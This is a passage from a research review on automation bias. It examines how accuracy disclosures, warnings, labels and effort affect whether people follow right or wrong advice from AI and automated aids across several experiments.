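Participants' accuracy could hardly have changed much, though. Copying the program would have given them a score of 93%, only about five points higher than they scored alone. Someone who follows the program less also loses accuracy when it is right but regains part of that loss when it is wrong. According to the model, participants accepted just under a third of the wrong answers from the "95%" program and about a quarter of those from the "70%" program, and rejected 9% and 10% of the right ones, respectively. Both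 differences are in the direction expected if people rationally rely more on a program described as more accurate. The effect of the description differed significantly between right and wrong advice in the model, but none of the direct comparisons between descriptions was significant, and only 14 pairs came with wrong advice. Stated accuracy could therefore still have a modest effect on reliance.

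An earlier study of the same task, Carragher and Hancock's *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (2022), supports the same conclusion. It used harder photographs, on which participants were right about three quarters of the time alone, so good advice could help them more. The simulated system was right on either 92.9% or 54.8% of pairs. Participants knew the exact figure in one experiment, but in another they knew only that the system would be right on "most" pairs.

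| System's accuracy | What participants knew | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.9% | The exact figure | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | "Most" | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 54.8% | The exact figure | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | "Most" | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Knowing the figure made no significant difference with either system. The comparison was not very precise, and the gain in d′ from the better system could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 smaller to 0.3 larger when people knew its accuracy. Carragher and Hancock excluded people who could not recall the number afterwards, so the result was not simply due to participants overlooking it. Participants who were told only "most" instead of a figure still benefited from the better system and were not misled by the worse one, so they had probably noticed some of its mistakes.

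People did not follow the advice consistently even when they knew it was almost always right. In another of Carragher and Hancock's experiments, participants knew that the system was right on 97.6% of pairs, or 82 of the 84 they saw with its advice. They scored 83.5%, which is about 14 mistakes each. At most two of those mistakes could have come from accepting wrong advice, so the average participant overruled about 12 right answers or more. The odds in favour of the system's answer were 41 to 1, compared with roughly 3 to 1 for the participant's own. People who worked with the 92.9% system and knew its accuracy scored 84.0%. Raising the stated accuracy by nearly five points apparently did not improve scores, although the comparison is between separate experiments.

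Older research suggests that telling people how reliable a system is changes their beliefs more readily than their behaviour. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use of Automation*, gave people a system that was right 75% of the time and described it as 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. At first, people expected the reliability they had been told. After the first day, those told 90% lowered their estimates to a realistic level, while those told 60% continued to underestimate the system. But the groups differed little in how much they used it.

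In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found that a model's stated accuracy affected how often people revised their predictions to match the model's. The accuracy people observed also affected how often they did this, and the effect of stated accuracy depended on it.

### When the figure is disappointing

Disclosure has clearer effects when the adviser is worse than people assume. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, showed this with transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. Participants earned money for picking the honest contestant, and guessing would succeed a third of the time. After reading five transcripts and making their choices, they saw an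 AI's choice for each and could keep their own or switch. The AI's choices came from the language model GPT-4, and the researchers selected them so that one, two or three of the five were right. Some participants knew the AI's accuracy (20%, 40% or 60%) and others did not.

With three contestants to choose from, an AI that is right 20% of the time does worse than guessing. Each of the two contestants it doesn't name has on average a 40% chance of being the honest one, so a rational listener who knows the AI's accuracy should never switch to its choice. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the contestant it names is three times as likely to be honest as either of the others, and someone who can do little better than guess should nearly always switch.

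Participants who did not know how accurate the 20%-accurate adviser was relied on it and became less accurate than they had been alone. Telling participants its accuracy prevented this loss. The 40% adviser did not improve participants' accuracy, whether or not they were told its accuracy. The 60% adviser did, and participants relied on it to a similar extent whether or not they knew its accuracy.

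Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants how good they expected the AI to be. Participants expected it to perform much better than the two weaker advisers did and about as well as the best one, so only the lower accuracy figures differed much from what they expected. This may explain why disclosing a high accuracy so often has little effect. Comparisons between the three advisers are shaky because their transcripts differed, and participants did worse on the 20% set even before they saw any advice. Comparing participants who were told the accuracy with those who weren't avoids this problem, because both groups read the same transcripts.

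The 54.8% accurate face-matching system did no such harm when people weren't told its accuracy, probably because people are fairly good at matching faces and can see that some of the advice is wrong. But they are barely better than chance at spotting the honest contestant, so they have almost nothing to check the AI's advice against. A stated accuracy should matter most when people have little ability to judge the advice themselves.

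### Telling people the false alarm rate

Two settings of a system can be equally accurate but produce different kinds of errors, and users need to know about that difference. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 adults to find mines in sonar images of the seabed. A target-recognition system drew a box around anything it classed as a mine. The system was right on 83% of images at both of its settings. At one setting, it gave false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine. At the other, it gave false alarms on 24% of them but missed fewer mines.

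Half the images contained a mine. At the lower setting, a box meant odds of 6.5 to 1 that a mine was there, and no box meant odds of 4 to 1 that it was not. At the higher setting, the odds were 3.75 to 1 after a box and 7.6 to 1 after no box. A rational person who knew about the change would trust a box less and the absence of a box more, but should be about as ready overall to report a mine, because mines had not become more common.

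Half the participants learned which setting was in use and its false alarm rate, which helped them avoid shifting their response criterion along with the system's. Their criterion was almost the same at both settings (1.12 and 1.09). The uninformed participants reported mines more readily at the setting where the system did, and their criterion fell from 1.12 to 1.01.

But it did not make them better at finding mines. Sensitivity was no higher in the informed group, and participants averaged 81% or 82% correct with the system, compared with 84% in their second block of images without it. The informed group trusted the system more, even though the extra information was about its mistakes. The script also exaggerated those mistakes by giving the 12% and 24% as shares of "the trials", when they were shares of the images without a mine, or only 6% and 12% of all images. Knocton and colleagues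 recommend giving users such information to encourage trust and more appropriate reliance. Their data support the gain in trust much better than any improvement in how people used the system.

### "Extensive testing and training"

A claim of thorough testing is harder to use than an accuracy rate, because thorough testing can show that a system is right only 75% of the time. Someone told only that testing is complete should expect the adviser to be better than one still in development, but doesn't know how often it is right, which they need to know to weigh its advice against their own evidence.

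The largest experiment on such claims is by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using a guide to its distinguishing features. They first did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

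After the first answer, a "team member" recommended "friendly" or "enemy", and the participant could keep the answer or change it. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants were told that it had either "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or "was still undergoing testing and being trained". In about one round in nine, there was no recommendation and the first answer stood. The researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right, so the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other, and neither was better than chance. Participants received no feedback in these rounds that could have shown them this.

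Participants changed their answer on 23% of the rounds with advice. This differs from the switch rate defined earlier because it includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer. Random advice contradicts the first answer about half the time, so participants switched in at most about 46% of disagreements. Given what they knew, they had good reason to switch more often. They averaged 2.65 right out of 5 during practice, where guessing would give 2.5, and someone who can only guess loses nothing by deferring to any adviser that seems better than chance.

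Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised switching slightly, by 1.7 percentage points when the adviser was an AI and 1.6 when it was a human analyst. Making the aircraft harder to identify had about twice as large an effect. Participants who did badly in practice switched to the AI about equally often under either description, while those with perfect practice scores switched on about 20% of rounds when the AI was described as having completed its testing and 16% when it was not. The description also made little difference to people with below-average trust in AI, who seem to have already held views of the technology that one sentence didn't change.

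Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how reliance changes with people's background in AI, meaning their knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn describe the peak as automation bias and see the pattern as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge. But they counted switches to both right and wrong advice, so the people who switched most did not necessarily make the most errors because of the machine.

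### The same experiment at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. The table shows the share of rounds in which people in each group changed their answer.

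| Adviser | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still undergoing testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| All advisers | 6.5% | 11.6% |

The levels in this table are uncertain, because the paper's summary statistics put overall switching at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, about twice the levels in the table. The contrast between the groups is similar either way. Cadets switched nearly twice as often to an extensively tested adviser as to an untested one, while the public made no distinction. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human had no significant effect on either group.

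Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response to the description as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which they link to military training. A rational listener would respond the same way, although this could not have improved the cadets' answers when the advice was random. But the cadets may have responded to the description because they understood the task or were trying harder, rather than because of their military training. They were right on 77% of practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public sample. In the nine-country survey, too, the description of the AI affected people who were good at the task but not those who were bad at it.

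Kahn and colleagues also examined wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft for themselves. Cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of these rounds and the public in 18.2%, after adjustment for practice scores, background in AI, trust in AI, age and sex. The paper's headline figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. If the cadets' first answers were right more often than the public's, as they were during practice, then wrong advice also contradicted them more often, and they switched less despite having more chances to do so.

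The paper's figures for "algorithm aversion", about 45% in both groups, are less informative. Kahn and colleagues define it as rejecting right advice, but the figures are again shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. About half of those rounds had right advice, so cadets would have to have rejected nearly nine out of ten right recommendations to reach 45%. Cadets who were right on 77% of practice rounds cannot have disagreed with right advice that often. Most presumably agreed with it from the start and had no reason to switch.

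The comparison between the groups has other weaknesses. The public sample answered in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when AI was far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognising aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, but willingness to take an AI's advice might depend on it. The cadets were 72% male and all at one American institution, while the public sample was 43% male and came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the cadets the researchers contacted completed the survey. The adjusted analysis includes practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. These cadets were harder to mislead than the young people in the earlier survey, but the study cannot show that their training was the reason.

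### Warnings

Saying that an AI is wrong 20% of the time gives the same information as saying it is right 80% of the time, so a rational listener should respond to both in the same way. A general warning that AI can make mistakes is less informative, since most people already know this, but it may remind them to check, which is worth doing when checking is easy.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports experiments in which participants could very easily check the AI's labels. They classified fictitious tissue samples as diseased or healthy according to whether most of the cells were dark or light. For the first 60 samples, they also saw an AI's label, which was right on 50 and wrong on 10. The 10 mislabelled samples all had 40% dark cells in the first experiment and 60% in the two later ones. Participants then classified 25 samples without the AI.

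In the first experiment, which had 175 participants, students who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the samples that the AI had labelled wrongly. The figure was 20% for students who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, and 29% for those who read nothing about the AI's accuracy. Students who read about the 20% error rate did significantly better than the uninformed ones in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. The difference between the two wordings was far from significant (p = .997), although Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising error works better than emphasising accuracy.

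Differences in beliefs about the AI cannot fully explain these results. Students who had read "80% correct" later estimated that the AI had been wrong 35% of the time, while those who had read "20% wrong" estimated 27%. Yet the "80% correct" group followed its wrong labels somewhat more often. The uninformed students estimated 22%, the closest to the true rate of 17%, and followed the wrong labels most. An earlier experiment by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute describe, also found no difference between the two wordings. Participants accepted an AI's recommendations less often when they were given either figure than when they were given none. This would make sense if people who are given no figure assume that an AI is right more than 80% of the time.

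A second experiment, with 198 people, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. Participants who read it misclassified about 17% of the samples with wrong labels, compared with 30% for those who did not. The benefit lasted after the AI was turned off, when they misclassified about 14% of the same kind of sample, compared with 28%. In a third experiment, the warning gave some protection, but people who had both the AI and the warning still made more errors on this easy task than people who classified the samples alone.

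The warnings did not noticeably harm performance on the samples the AI labelled correctly, but participants hardly needed help with those. When people cannot easily check the advice, a warning might lead them to reject right and wrong answers alike. Advice that people have already seen may also still influence them despite a warning. Kokje and colleagues describe a face-matching experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which participants were more accurate when the AI's label was right, even when they were told to ignore the labels.

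### "AI" or "human expert"

A rational listener uses a label only as evidence about the adviser. The label might suggest how accurate the adviser is, or whether it is likely to make different mistakes from the listener. Once people know the adviser's accuracy, the label should make little further difference.

Many researchers have expected the label "highly accurate" to matter because of the "perfect automation schema", the belief that machines either work perfectly or do not work at all. Someone with this belief has high expectations of a new machine but quickly loses faith in it when it errs. Suppose a person thinks there is a 90% chance that a machine never makes mistakes and a 10% chance that it is faulty and right only half the time. They expect it to be right 95% of the time. A single mistake rules out the first possibility, so their estimate drops to 50%. If the same person expects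 a human expert to be right 85% of the time, one mistake is unsurprising and changes their estimate very little. The harsher reaction to the machine follows logically from the person's starting belief, although that belief is usually false.

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues proposed the schema in *The perceived utility of human and automated aids in a visual detection task* (2002) to explain a mismatch in their results. Students who had to spot a camouflaged soldier in photographs rated automated aids more favourably than human ones, but were more likely to neglect the automated aids.

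This pattern did not appear in every task. In experiments with loan applications, simulated X-ray images and a simulated chemical plant, people trusted a human expert more than an AI or a conventional decision support system. In the loan and X-ray tasks, an obviously wrong recommendation reduced trust in the machines no more than it reduced trust in the human. Participants did not expect their advisers to be perfect either. In the X-ray task, they judged the advisers to be about 77% reliable, although the advisers had been right in at least 90% of cases. The type of task is unlikely to explain the disagreement with Dzindolet's results, because the X-ray task also required visual detection. A more likely explanation is that the human adviser was an expert in these experiments but not in the earlier ones. These results are also ratings of trust rather than measures of reliance. In a face-matching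 experiment by Howard and colleagues, which Kokje and colleagues summarise, people trusted an AI's judgement more than another person's, but the source of the advice did not affect their performance.

In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, which measured behaviour, the effect of labelling an adviser as human or AI depended on how the adviser was described. Participants switched their answers most often for the human analyst when advisers were described as extensively tested, but more often for the AI when advisers were described as still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people prefer even a half-finished AI to a half-trained human, who might make all sorts of mistakes, but have most confidence in a fully trained human. If so, people told only that an adviser is "an AI" must guess how competent it is.

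## Following wrong advice and the evidence for automation bias

People who know that an adviser is 93% accurate still reject many of its right answers. They also accept some of its wrong ones, which researchers often call automation bias. Accepting a wrong answer is not always a sign of bias, though, because anyone who makes good use of a very accurate adviser will accept most of its rare mistakes.

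### What an experiment has to show

An experiment gives good evidence of automation bias if the advice was wrong, participants could have known better, and they made the error more often with the advice than without it. The second condition is not part of the usual definition, which requires only that the advice caused the error, but some hard cases show why it is needed.

If someone who is right 69% of the time alone copies a 95% accurate adviser on 1,000 cases, the adviser will be wrong on 50 of them. The person would have got about 35 of those 50 right alone, assuming the two make their errors independently. The advice therefore causes about 35 errors, but it also prevents about 295. The person has little chance of telling the two groups of cases apart, because the adviser is right in about nine out of ten disagreements. If those 35 errors count as bias, the person can avoid bias only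 by ignoring the adviser, which would mean about 260 fewer correct answers.

Now suppose that the same person also has a gauge that always shows the right answer and takes a second to read. Following wrong advice is then much harder to excuse, although that still depends on how much a second matters. If an error is as bad as losing ten minutes' work and the adviser is wrong 5% of the time, a check that catches every error is worth up to 30 seconds. It would therefore be careless to skip a one-second check, but not a two-minute one. Under a time limit, checking one case may mean missing the next, so even a short check can take too long.

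A quiz player who has no answer of their own and repeats an AI's wrong guess would have been wrong anyway, so the advice did no damage.

### When people could have checked

In *Automation*, Skitka's students followed about four of six wrong instructions although they knew that their gauges were accurate. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick appear to have published the same experiment as a journal article, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. If they ignored a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

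The omission errors pass the test easily, since the map and gauges were in view throughout. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. (The discussion in Skitka's NASA report gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six makes it 59%.)

There is no such comparison for the wrong instructions. Only one of the 39 aided students in the analysis followed none of the six, and nine followed all of them. Students who caught 97% of unannounced events seem unlikely to have pressed the wrong button this often by themselves.

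According to the article's abstract, participants without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 on average and students without it to 83.7. Students with the aid got about 11 more right on the 88 events that it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. The figure of six may be too high, because the totals add up only if the unaided students responded correctly to all six events where the aid's instruction was wrong. The students with the aid therefore showed automation bias even though the aid improved their overall performance.

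Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, made the AI's advice even easier to check. They used the same tissue-sample task as in their later experiments on warnings, with an AI that always mislabelled one kind of sample and labelled all the others correctly.

In the first experiment, 169 psychology students classified 60 samples with or without the AI. Those with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten samples it labelled wrongly, compared with 0.69 for those without it. Both groups made almost no errors on the other samples. In two later experiments with paid online participants, people with the AI misclassified 35% and 37% of the samples it labelled wrongly, compared with 6% and 7% for people working alone.

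These results also pass the test, since the evidence was right below the label and people without the label could read it. But the effect varied widely between students. In the first experiment, the standard deviation in the AI group was 3.17 errors, larger than the average, so a minority of students must have made most of the errors. The average rate of following the AI's mistakes, about a fifth, is therefore a poor description of most students.

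### When people have only memory or knowledge to go on

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants could check the advice only against their memory. In a simulated drone mission, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each one as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had as long as they liked to say whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot then gave its opinion, and they answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times.

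The robot's opinion was random and agreed with the participant half the time. The robot had introduced itself as fallible and stressed that the decision was the participant's to make. Participants received no feedback during the task on whether answers were right.

In the first experiment, 135 people worked with a robot that was either in the room or on a screen. Its location made no difference to how far they followed it. When the robot disagreed with them, they changed their answer 58% of the time. Their first answers were 72.1% correct, but their final answers on these trials were 53.8% correct. The second experiment tested 423 people online with three virtual robots. They changed their answer in 67% of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. A humanlike robot swayed them only slightly more than a plain machine that displayed its advice in a text box.

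UC Merced's news release *Study* (2024) summarises this as a fall in accuracy from about 70% to about 50%, but that is right only for trials on which the robot disagreed with the person's first answer. When the robot agreed, people almost always kept their answer, so accuracy hardly changed. Over all trials, final accuracy must have been roughly 63% in the first experiment and 53% in the second.

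The figures from the first experiment also imply that people used some judgement about when to change their answers. If their first answers were about as accurate when the adviser disagreed as at other times, they abandoned about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. The second experiment's reported final accuracy of 41.3% is harder to reconcile with the paper's statistical model, in which people were less likely to change right answers than wrong ones. Someone who changed 67% of answers without any judgement would have had a higher final accuracy, about 45%.

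The robot clearly caused the errors. Being asked to answer twice cannot explain them, since people changed only 1% or 2% of their answers when the robot agreed. It is less clear that participants could have known better. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that they might have inferred that a robot which disagreed half the time was faulty. That would have been difficult, because six agreements in 12 trials are weak evidence of a fault. If their errors were independent, a robot that was right 90% of the time and a person who was right 72% of the time would agree on about eight trials out of 12 on average, and on six or fewer about one time in six.

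Participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Someone who believes the robot is better at the task is right to defer to it in most disagreements. But participants were mistaken to believe this, because they had no evidence beyond the robot's introduction and manner. The experiment shows that people readily assume an untested machine is competent, which is worrying when the decision is whether to kill. It is weaker evidence that people neglect good evidence of their own.

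People who know a subject well are much harder to mislead. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in competitive tournaments, where teams worked with AI systems on questions designed to be hard for both people and AI. On each part of a bonus question, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave its final answer. The teams' initial answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers were right 81% of the time. An AI picked at random from the two would have been right 59% of the time.

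Teams dropped a right answer for an AI's wrong one 1.5% of the time and failed to adopt a right AI answer 3.7% of the time. Gor and colleagues conclude that under-reliance was the more common error. Over 1,440 decisions, that is about 9 errors of over-reliance and between 20 and 31 of under-reliance. The under-reliance count depends on whether the 3.7% is a share of all the team's wrong first answers or only of those where an AI had the right one.

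The two percentages are a poor guide to which mistake a team was more likely to make when it had the chance. The 1.5% is a share of all questions that teams first answered correctly, including those where both AIs agreed with the team and so could not have misled it. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time.

Most of the wrong AI answers that teams accepted are in neither figure. On about half the questions, teams had no answer or little confidence in the one they had, and they took an AI's answer 96% of the time. The AI was right in 73% of these cases. Accepting the wrong answers did the teams little harm, because they had no answer of their own to give up or only one they doubted.

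Agreement from an AI was riskier. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer about 60% of the time. This agreement probably kept some teams from listening to the other AI, a harm that a switch rate does not measure.

### Why people follow wrong advice

Alberdi (2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" encourages misunderstandings about why these errors happen. People who think they know the cause tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the possible causes. There are at least four proposed explanations: people may be saving effort, failing to look at the evidence, deferring to the machine as an authority, or leaving responsibility to it.

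**Saving effort.** In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied the effort needed to reject an AI's answer. Their 2,784 online participants checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. All could accept a figure or mark it as wrong, but half also had to type in the correct value whenever they marked one as wrong.

Those who had to type marked fewer figures as wrong. They let more errors through, which the paper's abstract emphasises, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and this difference disappeared after adjustment for age, attitudes and other characteristics. In signal detection terms, the extra work made people demand more evidence before objecting, without making them noticeably worse at telling right figures from wrong ones.

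So people do accept more advice when rejecting it takes more work. But Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without an AI, so their study can't show whether the errors people accepted were due to automation bias. Many participants also lacked the knowledge to recognize some errors. They caught 82% of the figures with a misspelling or mixed-up digits, but only 31% of those that broke a reporting rule, which they had to understand to see the error.

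The cockpit experiment gives little support to the idea that people save effort to spend it elsewhere. Students with the aid did no better at the tracking task than students without it and reported trying equally hard, so any attention they took off the gauges had no visible benefit.

Someone who follows a wrong instruction despite an accurate gauge may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and believed the machine anyway. Skitka tried to separate these possibilities by showing people both pieces of information. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. For each of 18 versions, they read how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. They generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. People showed no such preference in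 similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor either.

Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they do not check the other evidence, and that they use it properly once they have it. This is plausible, but reading that a gauge is 90% reliable is very different from noticing a gauge while trying to keep an aircraft on target. In the scenarios, when only one source called for action, such as shutting down the reactor, people also tended to follow that source even if it was the less reliable one. The aid in the cockpit experiment always prompted students to press something, so some of their commission errors may instead reflect a preference for acting over doing nothing.

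In another of Skitka's experiments, students whose instructors told them they must verify every directive followed about as many wrong ones as students who knew only that they could. This suggests that failing to look was not the main cause. Explaining the two kinds of error to students and advising them on how to avoid them reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors.

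People may also look at information without registering it. In a flight-simulator study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots who described their decisions afterwards tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. A pilot who remembers a confirming signal that did not exist may sincerely believe they checked.

Vicente and Matute's later experiments are the best evidence that inattention does not fully explain why people follow wrong advice. After 60 samples with the AI, participants classified another 25 without it. With no labels to copy, they had to look at the pictures, yet they still misclassified 18% of the samples of the kind that the AI had labelled wrongly, compared with 5% for people who had never seen the AI's labels. In the third experiment, the figure was 33%, about as high as the 37% among people while using the AI. The bias also extended to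 samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled. People who had worked with the AI put an average of 3.72 out of five of these in the category that its errors favoured, compared with 2.65 for those who had not.

Vicente and Matute offer two interpretations. People may need time to take back control of a task after leaving it to a machine, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI's labels. Learning explains the errors on the evenly mixed samples better, since slowness alone would not push people towards one category. Learning from a source that is right five times out of six would be fairly reasonable in most settings, but these participants had explicit instructions that contradicted what they learned. In the third experiment, 81% of participants said they had detected errors in the AI's advice, but noticing mistakes did not protect everyone. Classifying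 40 samples alone beforehand, which might have made people surer of the rule, gave no protection once the AI's labels appeared.

**Deferring to authority.** People sometimes obey an authority without believing it is right, and they might do the same with a machine. Holbrook and colleagues tested this indirectly by asking people how intelligent the robot was. Those who rated it as more intelligent were more likely to change their answers, which suggests that they believed it was competent. But they gave these ratings after the task, so those who had deferred to the robot already had a reason to think it intelligent. In the first experiment, people who deferred were no more confident in their final answer (48 out of 100) than in their first one (49), as if they had conceded without being convinced. In the second experiment, their confidence rose slightly, from 50 to 54.

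There is only poor evidence that people follow machines more readily than they follow other people, which we would also expect if machines had a special authority. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, people switched about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, and Holbrook and colleagues' study had no human adviser for comparison.

General beliefs about machines seem to matter. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their participants a week before the experiment, and those who were more favourable to AI let more errors through and were less accurate. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. But the experiment favoured scepticism, because four of the seven figures used to score participants were wrong. Rejecting everything would have scored 57%, and accepting everything 43%. With an adviser that is right 93% of the time, scepticism could easily make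 people less accurate.

A few early examples of the AI's work did not change how participants treated it. The AI's first three figures were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the others, and the two groups then performed about equally well. Participants may already have had settled opinions of AI, or those shown wrong figures may not have noticed the errors.

**Leaving responsibility to the machine.** Students in the cockpit experiment who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors. The correlation was .44 for omission errors and .66 for commission errors, the highest that Skitka reported. According to the labels in the report's table, students who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions made fewer commission errors (r = −.44), but the report's text interprets this correlation the other way round. The 39 students who completed the questionnaire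 did so after the flights, so those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they had done, rather than a feeling that caused their errors.

Making people responsible has done little to reduce automation bias. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, regardless of group, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which reminding users that the final decision was theirs did not help either. Skitka's students missed as many events and followed as many wrong directives in pairs as they did alone.

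None of the four explanations covers all the evidence. Failing to look explains the missed events in the cockpit well, since attention was scarce there. But it cannot explain why people repeat an AI's mistakes after it is switched off, or why they give up a remembered answer because a robot gives a different one. Those errors depend on people believing that the machine is more likely to be right than they are. The evidence is weaker for deference without belief and for shifting responsibility, because it consists mostly of what people said afterwards.

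### Do uninterested participants produce the effect?

Most of these participants were students earning course credit or online workers paid a small fee, and they may have followed wrong advice because they did not care about the answer. If so, a radiologist or a pilot would behave differently, and boredom would explain the results better than automation bias.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, make the best case for this objection. They compared studies of AI systems that help people analyse data, and report that nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with expertise, such as medical students, but on tasks outside their work. Three tested experts on realistic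 versions of their own tasks and found much weaker evidence of automation bias. The four studies that did not find it also tested experts on their own kind of work.

The pattern is striking, but the sample supports only limited conclusions. The counts of five, two and three add up to ten studies, not nine, and the list of nine includes one study twice. Ziadeh and Knoche also count how many studies found the effect without comparing its size or considering whether the studies that did not find it were large enough to detect it.

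Even with a correct count, the comparison could not isolate the effect of motivation. Experts differ from crowd workers in knowledge as well as motivation, and a person who can recognise a wrong answer is less likely to accept it. As Ziadeh and Knoche acknowledge, most of the studies that found automation bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging what is in front of them. The comparison between West Point cadets and young civilians has the same problem, because the cadets were harder to mislead but also better at the task.

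Experiments that vary motivation directly give the objection less support. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. But the bonus was small and most people could not expect to win it, so larger stakes could still have an effect. Holbrook and colleagues tried to make participants take the task seriously by showing them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike. Participants said they took it seriously, and they were more reluctant to abandon an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy", but they still changed their answer in most disagreements with a robot whose advice was random.

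Motivated experts also make these errors, at a lower rate. The quiz players were competing in their own hobby, yet they sometimes gave up a right answer when two AIs agreed on a wrong one. BrainFacts also describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans for torn ligaments. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. If the researchers are right, these figures imply that the AI misled clinicians on just under 2 scans in 100, but reduced their total errors from about 13 in 100 to fewer than 4.

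## How advice enters a fast decision

People who have to answer quickly make more mistakes, with or without an adviser. When there are only two possible answers, every mistake on a case with wrong advice also counts as following that advice. So if rushed people follow more wrong advice, the advice may be swaying them more, or they may just be making more errors. Evidence accumulation models can separate these possibilities because they predict how long answers take as well as which answers people give.

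### How the models work

Suppose someone has to judge whether a square of flickering dots is mostly orange or mostly blue. Each moment of looking gives slight evidence for one colour, and some of it is misleading. The person keeps a running total and answers when the total reaches a threshold. If the threshold is high, misleading moments have time to cancel out, so answers are slow but accurate. If it is low, answers are fast, but a short run of misleading moments can cause an error.

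People can meet a time limit by lowering their threshold, which is the amount of evidence they need before they respond. Researchers often change thresholds by asking people to be either fast or accurate (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026, *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*).

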